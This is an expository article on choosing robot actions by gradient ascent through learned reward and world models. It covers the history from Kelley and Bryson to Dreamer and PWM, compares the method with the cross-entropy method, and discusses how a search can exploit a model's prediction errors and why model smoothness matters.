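# Choosing Actions by Gradient Through a Learned Model, and How the Search Exploits the Model's Errors

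## The basic idea: asking a predictive model how to change an action

Gradient-based action selection is a method for choosing what a machine, such as a robot or a controller, should do next. It uses a learned model, a neural network that takes a situation and a possible action and predicts what will follow. If the prediction is a score and the network is differentiable, calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the score fastest. A computer can follow that direction in small steps to reach an action that scores much higher than the one it started with. Versions of the method go back to the late 1980s, and most of the recent work on it comes from robotics.

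Suppose a robot arm has to push a block across a table to a marked spot. The situation *s* might be a list of coordinates for the arm and block, or a camera image. The action *a* is a pair of numbers giving how far the hand moves, in centimetres, to the right and away from the robot. The arm first makes several thousand pushes, roughly at random. For each push, a computer records the situation, the action and a reward *r*, which is minus the distance in centimetres between the block and the mark afterwards, so the highest possible reward is zero. (Many robotics papers instead use a cost, such as the distance itself, where lower is better.) A network *f* with adjustable weights *w* then learns to predict *r* from *s* and *a*. Its output is called the predicted reward, to distinguish it from the true reward, which is what the push achieves when the arm makes it.

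The recorded pushes cover some situations and movements densely, others thinly, and many not at all. The training distribution is the range of situations and movements in these recordings, together with how often each occurs. Within that range, engineers can check the network's predictions against recorded pushes they held back from training. For a push unlike any on record, the network still outputs a number, but engineers have no recorded result to check it against.

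### One network, two derivatives

Training the network and choosing an action use much the same arithmetic, and a newcomer can easily confuse them. During training the computer compares the network's output for a recorded push with the reward on record, differentiates the squared error with respect to the weights, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w \big(f_w(s,a) - r\big)^2$$

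The step size η is a small positive number. Only *w* changes, since *s*, *a* and *r* are facts about a push that has already happened. Once training ends, the weights stay as they are. To choose a push in a new situation, the computer starts from some candidate action, differentiates the output itself with respect to the action, and moves the action uphill with a step size α:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha \, \nabla_a f_w(s,a)$$

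The vector on the right, the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to the action, is the action gradient. Repeating the step is called gradient ascent. Suppose the network predicts a reward of −5 for a push of 6 cm straight to the right, and the action gradient there is (0.8, −0.3). An extra centimetre to the right would add about 0.8 to the predicted reward, and a centimetre away from the robot would subtract about 0.3. With α = 1, the next candidate is a push of 6.8 cm to the right and 0.3 cm towards the robot. If the gradient stays roughly constant during the step, the predicted reward rises by 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73, to about −4.3. The gradient at the new point will differ a little, so the computer recalculates it and steps again, until the gradient is close to zero or time runs out.

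The arm does not move during this search. The recorded reward *r*, which keeps the network's predictions close to real outcomes during training, does not appear in the second formula.

A robot in motion may not have time for such a search. The alternative is to train a second network, called a policy, that outputs an action for a given state in one pass. Training uses the same action gradient. The computer carries the derivative back through the model to the action and then into the policy's weights, and adjusts those weights so that the policy's actions score higher. Once trained, the policy can quickly produce, for any state, roughly the action that the search would have found.

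### From a single push to a plan

Moving a block to its mark usually takes several pushes, and a good first push may look bad when judged alone. To plan a sequence of pushes, the computer needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment as well as the reward. When the robot uses a camera, another network usually turns each image into a shorter vector of numbers, called the latent state. The world model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with the next action produces a chain of predictions called a rollout. The number of steps in a rollout is its horizon.

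Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, define the planning problem as finding the sequence of actions that takes a given starting state to a last predicted state as close as possible to a given goal state. In Push-T, one of their test tasks, the planner has to push a simulated T-shaped block into place. Each action has two components, so a plan of 50 actions is a list of 100 numbers. Gradient-based planning treats the whole list as one long action and improves all 100 numbers together by taking repeated steps along the action gradient.

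Predictions drift away from reality as the rollout gets longer, so a robot that executed all 50 actions without checking its state along the way would often miss its target. The standard precaution is model predictive control (MPC). The planner searches for a sequence of several actions, the robot executes only the first one or the first few, and the planner searches again from the robot's new state. Each new observation corrects the drift, but every replanning step requires a new search.

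MPC with a short horizon doesn't account for rewards beyond that horizon. Many systems estimate them with a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward of taking an action in a state. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) combines all of these parts. Its planner rolls out a policy inside a world model to get five candidate action sequences, each three steps long. It adds the predicted rewards to a critic's estimate of the reward beyond the third step, and improves each candidate by gradient ascent on the total. The robot executes the first action of the best candidate. At the next time step, the planner starts again from a mixture of new suggestions from the policy and the actions it had already improved.

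### Following the slope or trying many actions

Searching for a good action doesn't strictly require a gradient. If the model is fast enough, a computer can try many actions and keep the best, and most planners that use learned world models do something like this. The usual method is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws many action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each one through the model, and keeps the small share with the highest predicted reward. It then fits the distribution's centre and width to the sequences it kept, and draws again. After a few rounds the samples cluster around one plan. CEM uses only the scores, so it works even where the model has no usable derivative.

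CEM is inefficient because it gets only a score from each sequence it samples, whereas a gradient shows which way to change every component of the action. Spieler and Behnke compared their planner with a close relative of CEM, model predictive path integral control, which averages the sampled sequences with more weight on the better ones. At every time step, that method runs 512 sequences through six rounds of three predicted steps, which takes 9,216 evaluations of the world model, while their planner needs 15. The saving in computing time is smaller than this ratio suggests, because the count leaves out the backward pass that each gradient requires. Spieler and Behnke note, drawing on earlier work, that the difference grows with the number of joints, because the space CEM has to sample grows exponentially with the dimension of the action, while gradient ascent only has to handle one more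 component for each added dimension.

Spieler and Behnke list three earlier studies, from 2020, 2023 and 2025, in which gradient-based planners did worse than planners that sample, and they present their own result as the first to reverse the order with a learned world model. One reason for the earlier results is that gradient ascent finds the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. Psenka and colleagues plot the distance to the goal along a successful run and find that it often has to grow before it can shrink. For example, an arm on the wrong side of a block must first move around it, and every step of that detour seems to make things worse. A planner that accepts only improvements may get stuck. CEM spreads its samples, so it has a better chance of finding the detour, although Psenka and colleagues add that sampling also gets worse as horizons lengthen.

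### Origins

Gradients were used to choose actions before learned models were. Kelley (1960) used them to improve whole flight paths, assuming that a known system of differential equations governed the vehicle. He traced the main idea to Richard Courant's 1941 address to the American Mathematical Society, and described his own extension of it to problems constrained by differential equations as heuristic. Bryson (1962), working with Walter Denham, turned steepest ascent into a systematic numerical procedure. It starts from a non-optimal flight programme, approximates the equations by linear ones close to that path, and computes how a small change in the controls at each moment would alter the end of the flight. Their examples included the fastest climb of a supersonic interceptor and the longest range of an orbital glider.

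This is nearly the calculation by which neural networks learn. In *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, Dreyfus (1990) pointed out that joining all of a network's training cases into one large network gives a standard optimal control problem, the kind for which Kelley and Bryson had supplied gradient formulas thirty years before. In both cases, a derivative is passed backwards through a chain of computations. But the flight engineers already had the equations for their system, which a robot in an unfamiliar setting lacks.

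In the late 1980s researchers began to replace them with a trained network. *A Dual Back-Propagation Scheme for Scalar Reward Learning* (Munro, 1987) addressed the problem that a teacher can rarely specify the correct output for every unit of a network. A single number for how well things went, the reward, is easier to get. Munro trained one network to predict this reward from the sensory input and the motor response. He then froze its weights and trained a second network, which would now be called a policy, to produce responses that increased the predicted reward.

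*Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (Jordan and Rumelhart, 1991) makes the point more generally. Supervised learning requires the error in the action, but the learner can observe only the error in the outcome, which the action produces through an unknown system. A learned model of that system can convert the outcome error into an action error. This approach became known as forward modelling. Brody described its core as building a differentiable model for cases where the evaluation concerns something other than the action itself, such as where a movement ended.

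The best-known demonstration is Nguyen and Widrow's *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), which trained a neural network to back a simulated truck and trailer up to a loading dock without moving forward. First, the truck backed up with random steering while a small network, the emulator, learned to predict the next position from the current position and steering signal. Nguyen and Widrow then trained a second network, the controller, to steer. On each attempt, the truck backed up until it hit something, and the computer measured how far the trailer was from its target position. It passed this error backwards through the emulator, step by step, to find how each steering signal should have changed. The emulator was needed because an error cannot be passed backwards through the truck itself. After about 20,000 attempts, in 16 lessons of increasing difficulty, the typical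 error was 3 percent of a truck length sideways and 7 degrees in the trailer's angle. The final error came from the truck's actual equations, and the emulator was used only to find the direction of the correction. This distinction matters for later work because a flaw in the emulator could send the controller the wrong way, but it could not make a bad parking manoeuvre count as a good one.

In the same year, Thrun, Moller and Linden's *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* dropped the separate controller and instead searched for actions when it was time to act. A simulated robot arm had to reach a rolling ball. One network proposed a plan of four actions, and nine rounds of gradient steps through a chain of four copies of the world model improved it. The arm executed the first action, and planning began again. A simple strategy made the hand chase the ball, but the planner found a short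 cut to where the ball was going to be. When the objective was changed so that the hand had to come down on the ball from above, the arm succeeded with twice as many gradient steps and no retraining. A policy would have needed new training. *Dream-MPC*, 36 years later, has the same general layout, in which one network proposes a plan, gradient steps through another refine it, and a single action is executed.

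### Recorded actions and new ones

Munro's tables contain an early example of a trained policy producing responses whose reward the model overestimates. In his first experiment, the reward could not exceed 0.8, but for two of the four input patterns the policy's responses had a predicted reward of 0.85 and an actual reward of 0.51. In a second experiment, with eight patterns, more training of the policy raised the actual reward for six of them. For the other two, the predicted reward rose from 0.78 to 0.82 while the actual reward fell from 0.50 to 0.44 for one and 0.43 for the other.

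For both patterns, the tables show that the policy moved the second motor unit away from its correct value of −1, from about −0.83 to about −0.70, because the predicted reward was higher there. Munro had trained the reward predictor on random responses in which every motor unit was exactly −1 or +1, since learning from the full range of values had been too slow. The predictor had no data between these extremes, so it was interpolating, and the policy followed a gradient that the interpolation had produced.

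A model's optimism about an action is the amount by which its predicted reward exceeds the true reward. Model exploitation occurs when a search raises the predicted reward by increasing optimism instead of true reward. Munro wrote that the actual reward would improve "to the extent that the predicted reward is reliable", and he could measure that reliability for the recorded responses. But the search is meant to find new actions, so the practical question is how far from the recorded actions the model's gradients still lead to actions that work.

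## How the action gradient is computed and used

To improve a single action, the computer needs only the update a ← a + α ∇_a r̂(s, a), where r̂ now stands for the predicted reward. In a plan of several actions, an early action affects later rewards as well as its own, because it changes every state after it. To account for all of these effects, the computer rolls the model forward once and then passes derivatives backward through the predicted states, from last to first.

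### The backward pass

Let *m* be the world model, so that the predicted next state is s_{t+1} = m(s_t, a_t), and let the plan have *H* actions. The aim is to raise the sum of the *H* predicted rewards. The backward pass keeps track of a quantity λ_t, which is the derivative of all predicted reward from step *t* onwards with respect to the state s_t. It measures how much the rest of the plan would gain if the state at step *t* shifted slightly. With λ_{t+1} in hand, the computer can work out both the action gradient g_t and the next λ:

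$$g_t = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial a_t} + \lambda_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_t}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial s_t} + \lambda_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_t}$$

The first term of g_t is the action's effect on the reward at that step. The second term is the action's effect on all later rewards, which the action can influence only by changing the next state. If states and actions are vectors, the derivatives of *m* are matrices and λ is a row vector, but the formulas stay the same. The full procedure follows.

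1. Take the current state s_1 and choose starting values for the actions a_1 to a_H.
2. Roll the model forward through all *H* steps and store the predicted states.
3. Set λ_{H+1} to zero. If a critic estimates the reward beyond the horizon, use the derivative of its estimate with respect to the last state instead.
4. Going backward from t = H to t = 1, compute g_t and then λ_t.
5. Replace each a_t by a_t + α g_t, and bring any action that exceeds its limits back inside them.
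6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the predicted reward stops rising.
7. Execute the first action or the first few, observe the new state, and return to step 1.

Standard neural-network software performs steps 3 and 4 automatically, so a programmer only has to write the forward rollout.

For example, suppose the state and the action are single numbers, the predicted next state is s' = 0.9s + 0.5a, and the predicted reward is −(s' − 1)² − 0.1a². The first term of the reward is highest at s' = 1, and the second is a small penalty on large actions. Suppose also that the state starts at s = 0 and the plan has two actions, both set to 0. The state then stays at 0, so each step has a predicted reward of −1, and the total is −2.

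The backward pass begins with the second action. At s' = 0, the reward rises by 2 for each unit of s', and each unit of action adds half a unit to s', so g_2 = 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Similarly, λ_2 = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. For the first action, the reward at its own step contributes 1.0 and its effect on the second step adds 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so g_1 = 1.9. The first action has the larger gradient because it moves both predicted states towards 1.

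A step size of 0.5 changes the actions to 0.95 and 0.5 and raises the predicted total from −2 to about −0.49. At the new point the gradients are only 0.63 and 0.22, and a second step brings the total to about −0.35. The best plan, with actions of about 1.54 and 0.44, has a total of −0.32. A larger step can lower the total, because the gradient describes the reward only close to the current plan. A first step of 2 instead of 0.5 would have lowered it to about −5.6.

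*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same planning problem as Psenka and colleagues, in which the cost depends only on the last predicted state's distance to the goal. The reward terms in the recursion are then zero at every step before the end, so the first action's gradient depends entirely on a signal passed back through the whole rollout, which can explode or vanish over many steps. In their experiments, Agrawal and colleagues use a cost that also favours intermediate states close to the goal, which gives the earlier actions a more direct signal.

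### Step size, limits, starting points and re-planning

A common way to control the step size is to divide the gradient by its length, so that α alone determines how far the plan moves. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) does this and reports what happens when α is too large. On a simulated humanoid, one step with α = 0.02 lowered the predicted cost of a plan by 0.398 on average, while one with α = 0.05 raised it by 0.128. Unlike model exploitation, this failure makes the predicted cost worse, so a planner can detect it without executing anything. It can score each changed plan again and discard any whose predicted cost rose.

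Motors also have limits, and the simplest way to keep actions within them is clipping, which sets any value beyond a limit to that limit. If the actions in the example could not exceed 1, the second update would push the first action to 1.26 and clipping would return it to 1. Further steps would then raise the second action to 0.79 to partly compensate, and the total would settle at −0.44. Alternatively, the computer can search over an unlimited number *u* and use a = tanh(u), which always lies between −1 and 1. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) limits its policy's actions this way. But tanh is almost flat near the limits. At an action of 0.95 it passes back only about a tenth of the gradient, so an action close to its limit moves slowly even when it should move away.

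The example has a single peak, so any starting plan leads to it. With obstacles or contacts there may be many peaks, so planners usually start from several plans, improve each one separately and keep the best. The gradient planner in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti, 2020) starts from 20 random plans. Other planners, such as Spieler and Behnke's, start from plans suggested by a policy. On a graphics processor, extra starting plans add relatively little time because they can run in parallel, while extra gradient steps add more because each one has to wait for the last.

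Re-planning corrects later actions when the real state differs from the predicted one. In the example, the best plan relies on the first action bringing the state to 0.77. If the real state is 0.6, the planned second action of 0.44 is too small, and a new search over the remaining step gives 0.66.

### Discrete actions

Some actions, such as pressing one of several buttons in a video game, have no values in between, so there is no small change for a gradient to describe. One remedy, called relaxation, is to replace the choice with a set of weights that add up to 1, improve the weights by gradient, and then pick the button with the largest weight. But during the search, the model has to predict the result of pressing one button by 70 percent and another by 30 percent, which never happened in its training data. Munro's policy went wrong in a similar gap, between motor values of −1 and +1.

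The straight-through gradient avoids these impossible inputs. On the forward pass, the computer samples one button from the probabilities and gives the model only that button. On the backward pass, it differentiates as if the input had been the probabilities. The resulting gradient is biased, or wrong on average, because it belongs to a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the score. The other option is to use only the scores, as CEM and some methods for training a policy do.

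### Training a policy with the same gradient

A planner uses each gradient once, for the plan at hand. A policy keeps what it gains, because the gradient changes its weights. Munro trained his policy through a model of the immediate reward. The deterministic policy gradient, which David Silver and colleagues introduced in 2014, replaces that model with a critic, so the policy learns to raise the total future reward. Let μ_θ(s) be the action that a policy with weights θ outputs in state *s*, and Q(s,a) the critic's prediction. The gradient of the policy's expected total reward *J* is approximately

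$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\right].$$

The first factor is the critic's action gradient at the action the policy would take. The second is the rate at which that action changes with the policy's weights. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over states. Older policy gradients needed a policy that acted partly at random, since they worked by comparing the outcomes of different choices. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) summarises a result of Silver and colleagues that the gradient of such a policy becomes the deterministic policy gradient as the policy's randomness shrinks to zero.

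Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues turned this into a method for deep networks, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Using the gradient avoids dividing each joint's range into a few settings and having a critic compare every combination, of which there are almost ten million for ten joints with five settings each. In DDPG, the robot acts with some noise added to the policy's output and stores each step as a state, an action, a reward *r* and a next state s'. The critic learns to match the target r + γQ(s', μ(s')), where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The policy then follows the gradient above, computed by what *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes as backpropagation through the combined critic and actor networks (the actor is the policy).

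DDPG has no world model and no rollout. Its critic estimates the total future return as a single number, so the action gradient is computed through the critic alone rather than through a sequence of predicted steps. This makes the gradient depend entirely on the critic. *ACE* (2018) notes that DDPG's updates have not been proven to improve the policy, although the method has succeeded in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) lists overestimated values and sensitivity to settings as DDPG's weaknesses.

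Stochastic value gradients, which Nicolas Heess and colleagues introduced in 2015, again use a world model. *Imagined Value Gradients* (Byravan, Springenberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the original method as one that uses the model to assign credit along recorded trajectories. The states come from the recording, and the learned model supplies the derivatives that connect them, much as the emulator did for Nguyen and Widrow's truck. The policy may choose actions at random. To differentiate a random action, the method uses reparameterisation, which writes the action as a = μ(s) + σ(s)ε, where ε is a random number drawn beforehand. Once ε is fixed, the action depends smoothly on the policy's two outputs, μ and σ, so it can be differentiated with respect to them.

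Byravan and colleagues then replaced the recorded trajectories with imagined ones. Their method starts from a recorded situation and runs the policy inside the world model for several steps. The recursion from the beginning of the section gives a gradient for each imagined action, and the chain rule carries these gradients to the policy's weights. Because the trajectories are imagined, errors in the model can now distort the predicted states and rewards as well as the direction of the update. To limit this, the researchers average the gradients of rollouts of different lengths. On simulated lifting and stacking tasks with camera images, their final policies were as good as those of strong methods without a world model, and in several cases training them took less data.

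Dreamer, the system in *Dream to Control*, applied the same idea to 20 simulated control tasks with image input. Its policy acts in rollouts of latent states. Its critic scores states, not state-action pairs, so the critic's derivative can reach an action only through the world model. Hafner and colleagues report an average score of 823 out of a maximum of 1,000 after 5 million environment steps. PlaNet, an earlier system that plans with CEM in the same kind of world model, scored 332. The best method without a world model reached 786 after 100 million steps. The gap between Dreamer and PlaNet can't be credited to the gradient alone, because PlaNet also lacks a critic and ignores rewards beyond its horizon.

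*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes the next version, DreamerV2, whose policy can learn from gradients through the world model, from an older method called Reinforce, or from a mixture of the two. Reinforce draws actions from the policy, rolls them out in the model, and makes an action more likely if the return exceeded the critic's prediction. Like CEM in planning, it uses the model's scores but not its derivatives. Its estimate of the policy's gradient is correct on average for the model in use but noisy, whereas the straight-through gradient is less noisy but biased. Reinforce worked substantially better on Atari games, which have discrete actions, while the gradient through the model worked substantially better on continuous control.

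The first preprint of DreamerV3, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), kept this division. The version published in *Nature*, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), uses Reinforce for both discrete and continuous actions, with a single set of settings for more than 150 tasks. So strong continuous control doesn't require the action gradient, even with a differentiable world model. It is less clear whether Reinforce is also the better choice there. The published version has other changes, such as training the critic partly on recorded trajectories, so comparing its scores with the preprint's would not show the effect of the estimator alone. Imagined rollouts also take little compute, and DreamerV2 could run 2,500 of them in parallel on one graphics processor. Averaging over so many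 makes the noise in Reinforce easier to tolerate than it would be on a real robot.

### Cost as the number of action dimensions grows

A planner has to find its action while the robot waits, so it can run far fewer rollouts than are available when training a policy. This makes the exponential growth of CEM's search space matter most in planning. If a good plan needs the right sign in every component, a random plan with two components has a one in four chance of being good, and one with 20 has less than a one in a million chance. CEM doesn't have to get every sign right in one draw, but it still needs some samples that score higher than the rest because their actions are better.

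Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this in a toy world where a planner applies forces to a point mass to steer it around a soft obstacle towards regions of high reward. They used the true equations of motion and their exact derivatives, so the results were not affected by errors in a learned model. Each planner had 20 plans and ten rounds. As the number of action dimensions rose from 2 to 20, CEM's reward fell significantly. But 20 is a small sample by current standards, and with more samples the decline would have started at a higher number of dimensions.

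When Bharadhwaj and colleagues added more obstacles and made them ten times stiffer, the planner that used only gradients got stuck, because the derivative jumps at a hard contact. They therefore combined gradient steps with CEM. In each round, the combined planner takes one gradient step on every plan, ranks the results, and fits CEM's sampling distribution to the best few. It keeps those few for further improvement and replaces the others with new samples. The gradient steps improve each plan locally, while the new samples give the planner a chance to escape a poor local optimum. With the stiffer obstacles, the combined planner found better plans than gradient steps alone.

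The advantage was smaller with learned models. Bharadhwaj and colleagues replaced CEM with the mixed planner in PlaNet and compared the two on six simulated tasks. The improvement was statistically significant on only two of them, a pendulum and a running "half-cheetah". The comparison also favoured the mixed planner, which had the same number of rounds and plans as CEM but used extra computation for gradients.

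Cai and colleagues removed this advantage by giving both planners the same compute budget. They tested 52 trained copies of TD-MPC2, a world model with a critic, across 32 simulated tasks. A forward rollout counted as one unit and a gradient as three, because the backward pass takes about twice the work of the forward pass. One planner sampled 248 sequences in each of four rounds. The other sampled 192 in each round and used the rest of the budget to take two gradient steps on copies of the best eight. The gradient steps raised the return by an average of 67.8 points on ten of the models and by 0.2, indistinguishable from zero, on the other 42. Cai and colleagues had selected the ten before this comparison because an earlier test had shown large improvements in predicted cost on them.

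Nine of the ten models control a simulated humanoid or dog, whose three-step plans contain 63 and 114 numbers respectively. This fits the expectation that gradients help when there are many dimensions, but doesn't prove it. No other tasks had plans with so many numbers, so the effect might come from something else about these two bodies. The average gain was also larger for the humanoid (81.3 points) than for the dog (33.4), although the dog has more joints to control.

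A separate test suggests that the gradient gives a useful direction for small changes to plans that are already good. Cai and colleagues compared one gradient step with a local search from the same starting plans. The search tried three random changes of equal length and accepted the best one only if the model predicted an improvement. When they ran the resulting plans in the simulator, gradient steps led to higher true rewards on all three reported tasks (a running humanoid, a hopping robot and a running two-legged walker).

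With equal budgets, a decision on one graphics processor took 41 milliseconds with gradient steps and 8 without, because CEM can score all samples in a round at once while gradient steps have to run in sequence. When the processor handled 32 episodes together, the ratio fell to about 1.6. Cai and colleagues did not test how well CEM would do if it used the extra time for more samples. With a heavier model, gradient planning can be faster than CEM. Using a large image-based world model on Push-T, Agrawal and colleagues' gradient planner took between seconds and a couple of minutes to optimise one plan, while CEM took between a few minutes and more than half an hour. CEM also did worse than gradient planning on recorded human movements with 48 action dimensions, at the longest horizon they tried.

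Cai and colleagues distinguish two ways a planner can fail. It may miss a plan with a better predicted cost, or it may find the plan with the best predicted cost when another would work better in reality. Gradient steps can reduce only the first kind of failure. In the initial version of their comparison, gradient steps improved the predicted cost for 51 of the 52 models, but control clearly improved for far fewer.

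## What smoothness contributes, and what it does not guarantee

If a learned model is smooth, a small enough step up its gradient must raise the predicted reward, so it is unsurprising that Cai and colleagues' gradient steps raised it so consistently. The proof doesn't involve the true reward, so it doesn't show that control will improve.

### Differentiable, smooth and concave

A learned reward function *f* is differentiable if it has a gradient at every action. It is smooth if, in addition, its gradient changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the action:

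$$\|\nabla f(a) - \nabla f(a')\| \le L\,\|a - a'\|$$

A function is concave in the action if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph, so any peak is also the function's highest point. A function can be smooth without being concave. For example, sin(20a) is smooth with L = 400 but has a peak every 0.31 units.

Smoothness limits how far a straight-line forecast can go wrong. For a step *d* from an action with gradient *g*,

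$$f(a+d) \ge f(a) + g\cdot d - \tfrac{L}{2}\|d\|^2$$

With a step size of 1/L, the step is d = g/L. The middle term then adds ‖g‖²/L and the last term subtracts at most half of that, so the predicted reward rises by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). In the two-action example of the previous section, L is about 1.4 and the starting gradient is (1.9, 1.0). A step size of 1/L, or 0.72, therefore raises the predicted total by at least 1.65, and the actual gain is 1.66. Any step size below 2/L, here 1.43, raises the prediction. The step size of 2 that lowered the total to −5.6 was above this limit.

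If the predicted reward has an upper limit, the total gain is limited too, so the gradient must shrink towards zero as the steps continue. The search then approaches a flat point, typically a local peak. That point is guaranteed to be the best action according to the model only if the predicted reward is concave. And since *f*, *g* and *L* all belong to the model, a smooth model that overrates a bad push lets the computer climb steadily towards it.

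Not every network has a finite *L*, and much depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The popular ReLU, which outputs the larger of its input and zero, gives a network made of flat facets, and the gradient jumps where two facets meet. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) builds networks with a known *L* for a robot navigation planner that repeatedly approximates its model by a linear one. It limits the steepness of the function with spectral normalisation, which scales down any layer that would stretch a change in its input by more than a set factor. A function with modest slopes can still have sharp corners, so the paper also rounds the corners of the activation function over a small width δ, which gives a bound on *L* that grows as 1/δ.

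Such bounds are conservative. For a network of three layers, each with a stretch factor of at most 1, Younger's formula with δ = 0.05 gives an *L* of up to 57, so the guaranteed step size would be only 0.018. Younger's planner instead tests each step and rejects it if the improvement in the model is less than a quarter of what the linear approximation predicted.

### Rewards without a slope

Many tasks reward only success. Suppose a push earns 1 if the action is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist, so gradient ascent from an action of 0 never moves. Now suppose the motor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every action. The average reward is the probability that the noisy action reaches the threshold:

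$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-1}{0.5}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an action of 0, the average reward is only 0.02, but its slope is about 0.11, which is large enough to guide the search. With a noise level of 0.1, the slope there would be smaller than 10⁻²⁰. Wider noise helps a search that starts far away, but it also blurs fine detail, so a narrow range of excellent actions may score lower than a broad range of mediocre ones.

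The averaging has to come before the differentiation. If a simulator differentiates each noisy trial separately, every slope is zero, and so is their average, although the average reward has a slope of 0.11. The slopes are also identical, so their spread gives no sign of the error. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) describes this bias in simulators with discontinuous or nearly discontinuous physics, and notes that the variance of the samples alone cannot reveal it. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the bias is the main obstacle. It reports strong results on simulated robot tasks from a method that stabilises the variance at each step without looking for discontinuities.

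When a network is trained on squared error, its best prediction for an input is the mean of the rewards recorded with that input. Identical inputs lead to different rewards if the recordings contain the intended action and the motor adds noise, or if the camera misses something relevant, such as friction. The mean is then a real property of the task, and with enough data the network's slope can approach the real slope of the probability of success.

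When the inputs fully determine the outcome, the best fit is the step itself. A network usually still turns the step into a ramp, because its data and training are finite and its activations and weights limit how sharply its output can change. Near the threshold, where the data include failures on one side and successes on the other, the ramp probably slopes the right way. Far from the threshold, the data contain only failures, and any slope comes from the network's design.

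Engineers can make the model smoother by choosing smooth activations, penalising large weights, adding noise to recorded actions or training on adversarially perturbed inputs. Some such measure may be necessary because the usual training objective for world models does not encourage smooth input gradients, as Agrawal and colleagues point out.

### PWM: a smoothed model against the true simulator

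*PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether gradients from a smoothed model can be more useful than gradients from exact physics. When a robot's foot hits the ground, the forces change abruptly, and derivatives of the true motion become unreliable. Georgiev and colleagues argue that following the gradient of a regularised network works better, even though the network has learned the motion only approximately.

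Georgiev and colleagues' first example is a ball thrown towards a wall at a fixed speed. The thrower chooses the angle and wants the ball to travel as far as possible, but a ball that hits the wall sticks to it, so the distance jumps at the angle where the ball just clears the top. They trained two small networks on 1,000 throws, one with ReLU and one with SimNorm, which divides a layer's outputs into groups and makes the values in each group positive and sum to 1. They then ran a gradient search from the same starting angle on the true function and on both networks. The ReLU network had the smaller prediction error, 0.71 against 1.13, but the search on it ended 16.05 short of the best distance. The search on the true function ended 16.85 short, and the search on the SimNorm network only 3.47 short. These results come from one starting angle in a problem with one variable, so they are more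 an illustration of the argument than a test of it.

The main experiment used five simulated walking and running tasks. PWM trains a policy by passing gradients back through 16-step rollouts of a world model, and uses a critic to estimate later rewards. Its closest rival, SHAC, has a similar policy and critic but differentiates the true simulator. The table gives final rewards as multiples of PPO's final reward. PPO is a standard method that learns by trial and error without differentiating a model or simulator. Each figure averages the middle half of ten runs.

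| Task | Action components | SHAC (true simulator) | PWM (learned model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Ant | 8 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Anymal | 12 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| Humanoid | 21 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| SNU Humanoid | 152 | 1.44 | 1.36 |

PWM did better than SHAC on three tasks and worse on two, including the last, where the policy controls 152 muscles. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that PWM does not scale well to this task, and mention how hard it is to collect enough data for a body with so many controls. PWM's results there also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56 against SHAC's 0.08. The shortfall could therefore be chance, but PWM showed no sign of the advantage it had on Hopper and Ant. It still did far better than TD-MPC2, which started from the same pre-trained world model and scored only 0.26.

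Before comparing PWM with SHAC, Georgiev and colleagues trained each world model on 20,480 episodes that SHAC had generated, including its best ones, and they continued to update the model while the policy learned. The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning a model is more efficient than using the simulator. With a large model already trained on 80 tasks, PWM learned a policy for each task in less than ten minutes. It earned up to 27 percent more reward than TD-MPC2, and it didn't have to plan at every step as TD-MPC2 did.

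Two further experiments bear more directly on smoothness. When Georgiev and colleagues made the contacts in Hopper stiffer and more realistic, SHAC's reward fell by 48 percent while PWM's stayed about the same. They also trained world models for Ant with ReLU, with a smooth activation called Mish, and with Mish plus SimNorm. The less regularised models predicted the recordings more accurately, and their policies improved faster at first but levelled off at lower rewards. Hopper, Anymal and Humanoid showed a similar pattern.

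Georgiev and colleagues conclude that designers should value smoothness above accuracy in a world model. Their results support the narrower claim that lower average prediction error doesn't ensure a better policy. In another test, PWM needed a world model with more training to earn high rewards, so smoothness doesn't make a badly fitted model useful. They also did not measure how close each model's gradients were to those of the true physics, and a regularised model may have much more accurate gradients even if its predictions are slightly worse.

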